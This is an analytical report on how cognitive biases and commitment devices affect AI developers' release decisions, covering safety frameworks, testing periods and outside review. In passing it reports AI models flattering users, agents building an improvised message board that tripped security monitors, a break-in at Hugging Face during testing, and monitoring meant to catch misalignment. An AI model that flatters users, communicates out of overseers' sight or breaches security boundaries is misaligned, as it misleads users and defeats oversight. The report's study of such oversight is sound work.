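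*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether a training game improved judgement in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Business students in Paris played the game for 80 to 100 minutes and learned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In an ordinary class, before or after the training, they decided whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day. Withdrawing would be expensive, and the case made racing look attractive. One chart showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and suggested no clear pattern. Only students who compared it with a second chart, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

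*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* analysed the decisions of 290 students. Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained students, which is still a majority. The paper originally described this as a 29 per cent reduction, but the difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19 per cent of the untrained figure. The journal's abstract now gives 19 per cent.

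Students also picked their own training sessions, so the experiment wasn't fully random, and those who trained early may have differed from the rest. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and other characteristics and found a similar effect. When they compared only students who had trained within a few days before or after the case, the effect was at least as large. But those groups were small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

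Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and they were less confident in their decisions. The training may simply have made them cautious. Sellier and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for confidence, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better check. This matters for AI developers, who need people who can recognise a safe model as well as a dangerous one.

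Wider evidence supports a small benefit from training. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with almost 11,000 participants. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review, reports that the effects were modest even where the training worked. Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had a semester of practice with others who had taken philosophy classes without it. It found large effects that lasted up to 16 months, but no improvement on the gambler's fallacy.

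The racing case is closer to a launch decision than most laboratory problems are, but its data contained a correct answer, while release committees often have to decide on inconclusive data. The game also targeted confirmation bias, so the result is little evidence that training can correct the planning fallacy or present bias. Training might help most with a specific habit, such as asking to see the tests a model passed alongside those it failed.

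### Betting on the outcome

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract that pays $1 if a product launches by the end of June costs 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60 per cent. An engineer who knows that the software is in trouble can profit by selling, without contradicting the boss in a meeting.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a large company they did not name. The markets forecast better than the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25 per cent lower. Because that measure squares each error, a 25 per cent reduction would cut a typical error of ten days to about 8.7 days.

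Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. This bias shrank over time, and experienced and successful traders tended to bet against it. A company can correct for such a bias if it keeps records of prices and outcomes. If events priced at 60 per cent happen only 45 per cent of the time, managers can treat a price of 60 per cent as a 45 per cent probability.

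An AI developer could run a prediction market on whether a set of tests will finish by Friday, or whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within 30 days of launch. Such questions resolve quickly, so traders can learn from their mistakes. A market on a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would give them almost no feedback. Some traders could influence the result, for example a tester who bets on a delay and then causes it. And a developer that limits knowledge of its models to a few staff may not have enough traders for a useful price.

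### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Many organisations ask somebody to play devil's advocate, arguing against a plan whether or not they believe the arguments. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere disagreement. Groups with a member who really held the minority view produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate could also prompt people to think of further arguments for what they already believed. One explanation is that people take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker is acting.

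These experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether they reached the right decision. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether groups did. As in the student president experiment described earlier, groups had to pool their members' information to find the best candidate, this time for a job. Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose the best candidate more often than groups that agreed, even when nobody had initially favoured that candidate. Disagreement seems to have made them discuss more of the information and for longer. A hurried release meeting may not allow that extra time.

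An assigned critic can still be better than none. The management researcher Charles Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. A developer can also narrow the gap between assigned and genuine dissent by giving the role to someone who already has doubts. To find that person, it could ask staff privately, before anyone learns what the executives think, whether they would release the model.

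### Use at AI developers

AI developers have published little about which of these methods they use. The closest documented practice is the critique that Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team wrote for Claude Opus 4.6. The team's role is assigned, like a devil's advocate's, but it reviews the evidence for itself and may sincerely disagree with the report. Google, the parent company of a frontier developer, has run prediction markets, though the ones Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied long predate today's models. There is no known public example of an AI developer using reference class forecasting or a premortem to decide on a release, but companies rarely publish their test schedules or internal forecasts, so they could be using either privately.

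It is also unclear which method a developer should try first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias*, a review of methods for organisations, notes a lack of studies comparing them. Reference class forecasting has the best record on schedules and requires little more than keeping the original plans. Whether the other methods are worth using depends on how much staff time they take just before a launch.

A developer could evaluate a new planning method by using it for a randomly chosen half of its individual safety tests. If 60 per cent of tests finish late under ordinary planning and the new method would reduce that to 40 per cent, the developer would need about 200 tests for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. It might run that many within a few releases. If it compared whole releases instead, it would need about 200 releases, which would take almost 30 years at seven a year.

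## Commitments, minimum testing periods and outside review

Executives who learn from a better forecast that their tests will take seven weeks can still launch after four. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that deters or prevents people from changing the plan later, whatever they believe by then. Safety frameworks, minimum testing periods and outside sign-off can all work this way, but only if the developer can't easily drop them.

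### Experiments on deadlines and locked savings

For two decades, the best-known evidence on deadlines as commitment devices was an experiment that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002. Participants had three weeks to proofread three documents. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly corrected 136 errors on average, while those with only a final deadline corrected 71.

That result is no longer usable. The journal retracted the paper in September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) had shown that 18 of the 20 people in one group had a "twin" with identical scores on all three documents, and that people who did well on one document did hardly any better than others on the next. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, called the evidence of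 tampering convincing. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" but said his records and memory could not explain them.

In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 people. The deadlines had no detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. But when participants could set their own deadlines, with a fine for each day late, about nine in ten did so. People may want to commit to deadlines even when doing so doesn't improve their work.

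Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment in which people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours in five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded without weekly targets, compared with only about 40 per cent with them. In an earlier experiment of their own, people with strict deadlines put off the work, misjudged how hard it was and ran out of time. A company that sets firm dates for its safety tests could also run out of time if it underestimates the work.

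Those experiments used deadlines to make people start sooner, whereas a developer tempted to launch early needs something to make it wait. A locked savings account is a closer comparison. Wertenbroch cites *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), in which a bank in the Philippines offered some customers an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a control group. But only 28 per cent of those offered the account opened one, so many people who need a voluntary commitment may not take it up.

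### Promises that their owner can cancel

The bank's customers could not change the rules when they wanted the money, but a developer can usually change its own. In the earlier testing example, another week of testing was worth 25 units and the delay meant a loss of 15. Suppose the executives have a β of 0.5, a stronger present bias than most experiments find. They plan to test, but on launch day the 25 feels like 12.5, which is less than 15, so they release the model. A promise to test changes nothing if they can cancel it without penalty. If cancelling brings an immediate penalty of more than 2.5 units, perhaps in embarrassment, they keep the promise. If the embarrassment comes later, it also feels half as large, so it has to exceed 5.

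A notice period would help more. Suppose the executives can cancel only with a month's notice. When they decide, both the cost of delay and the benefit of testing are in the future, so they compare a benefit of 12.5 with a cost of 7.5 and keep the promise. If they learn that a rival has raised the cost of delay to 30, they cancel, as an unbiased developer would. The notice period prevents reversals caused by present bias and still allows those made for good reasons, but it makes the company slower to respond.

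Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no such notice period. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also make the release decisions. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic's list of versions shows three more by 26 May.

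### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A safety framework sets out in advance what a company must do if a test reveals a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "high" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" ability also needs them during development.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax these rules if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't raise the overall level of risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

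OpenAI wrote down this clause for responding to rivals before using it, which is more honest than making an unannounced exception. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply, and the condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it appears. If criminals can already do 90 units of harm with a rival's model and OpenAI's would let them do 10 more, OpenAI could call the addition small. The next company could then make the same argument about its own model.

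OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The timing is consistent with present bias, which could lead a company to change its rules just before a launch, but a revision of this kind takes longer than a few days to write, and nothing public shows that o3 needed the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review, praises the clearer structure but objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

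The framework seems to have affected one release. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because the model's hacking ability might be critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public less than three weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have slowed the release even without the framework.

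### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. More powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial on biological risks had finished. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Some of the protections for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

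Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

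This argument is much stronger for a long pause than a short one. A company that stopped for two years might fall too far behind to influence anyone, but one that delayed a single model by four weeks would still have its staff, computers and customers. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to delay for a limited time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it better to break the commitments openly than silently later. The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first,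 and the organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Present bias could explain part of this history. Anthropic made the promise when dangerous models were far off and dropped it when they were close. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the tests meant to rule out one of the next thresholds, and staff got an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect. Anthropic maintained that the situation it feared, having to pause alone, "has not yet arisen".

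The new promises suit a competitive market better because even those about future models depend on what rivals do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises the same when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and in that case Anthropic has to match them.

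Those conditions are hard to meet. "Highly capable" means able to produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Several companies are close together in AI development and have few ways to check one another's safeguards, so neither situation may ever clearly arise. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either situation has arisen.

New information explains less of the policy change. Unclear test results are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but they justify caution as much as flexibility. Anthropic had previously responded to doubt by adding protections. In May 2025, under its old policy, it turned on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and it credits that policy with pushing staff to develop those safeguards. The policy changed how Anthropic released some models, but there is no public case in which the promise to pause stopped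 a release.

### Twenty working days

A minimum testing period is simpler than a framework because outsiders can verify it by counting days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", as miclchen quotes it. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations published the same year, similarly describes 20 working days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

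Neither text creates a strict legal minimum. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break those rules. But a developer that gives evaluators ten days has not automatically broken the law, because the code allows for exceptions. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from basic tests for a minor update to close inspection of a model whose abilities have increased greatly.

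Developers have rarely reported testing windows this long. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were about 15 working days. METR first received the model exactly 20 working days before the launch, though it is unclear whether it had access throughout. The UK institute's American counterpart had a week with Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice".

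The main advantage of a fixed minimum is that when the planning fallacy leads to a late training run, a company has to delay the launch instead of cutting testing short. In the earlier example, an overrun in training left only 1.6 of the four planned weeks for tests. If the company must test the finished model for four weeks, the launch moves from week 12 to the middle of week 15.

A 20-day rule would have affected several launches in the record:

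- **GPT-4o.** The final tests for catastrophic risks took about a week. A full 20 days would have pushed the launch into early June 2024, well after Google's conference. OpenAI would probably have used its fallback plan and presented an older version on the original date.
- **o1-preview.** METR received the model on 3 September 2024, so OpenAI could not have released it before 1 October, instead of 12 September.
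- **Claude Opus 4.6.** Apollo would have had until late February 2026 and might have built the experiments it wanted. Nobody knows whether the results would have changed Anthropic's decision.

The rule would probably not have stopped the ChatGPT update that flattered users, because OpenAI considered that update routine. The rule also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

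Applying the rule to every minor update would be wasteful, because an extra week of tests is worth little when a serious flaw is very unlikely. Exempting minor updates avoids this waste but lets the developer decide what counts as minor. The developer could also start the testing period early by handing over an unfinished version, or let testing fill all 20 days and leave no time to fix what the evaluators find. A useful rule would start the period when evaluators receive a nearly final model and add some days for repairs.

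Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that slowing down means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than waiting for a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This avoids pointless waiting, but an optimistic company will also be optimistic about how much time is enough. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders can check whether 20 days have passed far more easily than whether that confidence is justified.

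### What state laws require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law sets a minimum testing period or requires the state's permission to launch.

These laws give companies more reason to keep their published promises. In California, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a public case would also hurt its reputation. A developer can still weaken its framework, and it has 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and its reasons. A notice period would require the developer to explain the change before making it.

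Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In May, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers the California law and the EU code. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

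No documented release would clearly have gone differently under the state laws. The laws would have had the most effect where a company quietly did less than it had promised. For example, OpenAI promised to fine-tune its models when testing for dangers, but reportedly did so only for older ones. If that promise had been in a framework covered by the California law, OpenAI would have had to keep it, change the framework or risk a fine.

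### A second look at rushed decisions

Cohen, Gurun and Li's "holding tank", a second review for some of the drugs approved in busy periods, is another way to deal with deadlines. According to the Cato Institute's summary of their research, regulators approved an especially large number of drugs in December when they had approved relatively few earlier in the year. This suggests that they were trying to catch up. The drugs approved in those busy Decembers had even more reported side effects, which is another reason to focus on busy periods.

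A second review reduces the incentive to rush. With one in place, regulators could approve a drug on 30 December to finish their pending work before the year ends, but patients wouldn't get it until it had been reviewed again in January. An AI developer could similarly present a model at a conference and release it later. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-4o, whose new voice mode it demonstrated in May 2024 and then held back for more work.

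The developer would need a rule for choosing which releases to review again. A simple one is to include any model that received less testing than the company planned before training began. In the example of the late training run, another week of tests cost 15. That week was worth about 50 after 1.6 weeks of testing, but would have been worth about 10 after the full four. The rule would therefore delay the model tested for 1.6 weeks, but not one tested for all four.

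For a second review to work, the company must keep its original test plan, and the people who want to launch must not be able to edit it. The reviewers should also be different from the people who approved the model, because people tend to defend their own decisions. A second review of GPT-4o could have settled the dispute about its persuasion rating before the model was released to the public.

Nobody has tested a holding tank, even for drugs. Reviewers who know that someone else will check their work may become less careful. And if the second review nearly always confirms the first, a company under pressure will probably drop it.

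### Who can stop a release

Outside reviewers don't have a launch date to meet or money invested in the model. That should make them less prone to present bias and escalation of commitment, but most of them can only comment:

| Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the final decision |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually see the risk report after its approval; must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that rivals already pose |
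| Anthropic's external reviewers | Publish their comments |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Can delay a release |
| US government | Made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review only when its risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. It eventually wants reviewers to finish before the board sees the report, but has not promised this. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it.

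Outside reviews have so far come after launch. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in March, a month after the model's release. In May, METR (2026) published its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate research, and expected the company to revise that report. These reviews can improve the next decision and make a company's reasoning more careful, but they could not have stopped the release of Opus 4.6.

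In October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

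A reviewer with a veto might have decided either way on this evidence. METR's best guess would have justified a release if Anthropic had to show only that the risk was probably low, but METR's criticism would have justified a veto if Anthropic had to rule out a serious danger with confidence. Giving an outsider a veto therefore does little to settle a decision unless the rules also specify how strong the evidence must be. Giving more reviewers a veto also makes it more likely that an unusually pessimistic one will block a safe model.

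Reviews that are not tied to a launch avoid some of the time pressure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR could compare several companies at once, and no product launch depended on the results.

### OpenAI's rules for stopping

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted rules that apply well before a release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and had put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Automated monitors now check models during training and tests that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and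 research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule might have changed a documented decision. On 27 June, staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to the agents' improvised message board. The alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to stop if the system had given it the highest priority. The rule helps because staff now need proof to continue, whereas before, somebody had to argue for stopping. Being unsure is now enough reason to stop, even if nobody predicts a break-in.

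OpenAI could still weaken the rule. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If it cut monitoring, researchers would immediately notice the extra computing power, while the added risk might not cause any harm for months. A company with present bias would be tempted to make that cut, especially after a period without incidents.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out similar checks for the whole life of a model. The company now uses safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, including the move from research to use by staff. This addresses a weakness of staged deployment, in which each early stage can become an excuse to postpone safeguards. But OpenAI's own staff still conduct the reviews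 and decide what is good enough. The company showed that it can stop a launch without an outside veto when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though it was under unusual scrutiny at the time.

### Slowing down together

By September, several leaders of AI companies wanted the industry to slow down. Beaumont reports that Altman warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about pacing the frontier. The company's alignment lead quoted it and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", according to Mills. More than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI.

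A joint slowdown would ease the pressure to race but wouldn't correct the biases. In the testing example, a developer loses 15 from a week's delay without a close rival and 30 with one. Suppose an agreement brings the loss back to 15. An unbiased developer, for whom another week of tests is worth 25, would then keep testing. An optimistic developer that values the week at 10 would still release the model, and so would the executives with a β of 0.5, to whom the week feels worth 12.5.

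An agreement could have changed the GPT-4o launch, because OpenAI chose the date largely to get ahead of Google. It would have had less effect on the update that flattered users, which wasn't a response to a rival's launch. Calls alone don't seem to be enough. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1, although Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line.

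OpenAI later proposed specific rules, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed level of ability. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but did not say what the first level should be or how a company would pass the check.

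If rivals accepted such limits and let outsiders verify them, Anthropic could more easily get evidence that the conditions of its promise to delay had been met. Without verification, a company could agree to wait but keep training in secret, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect that it was.
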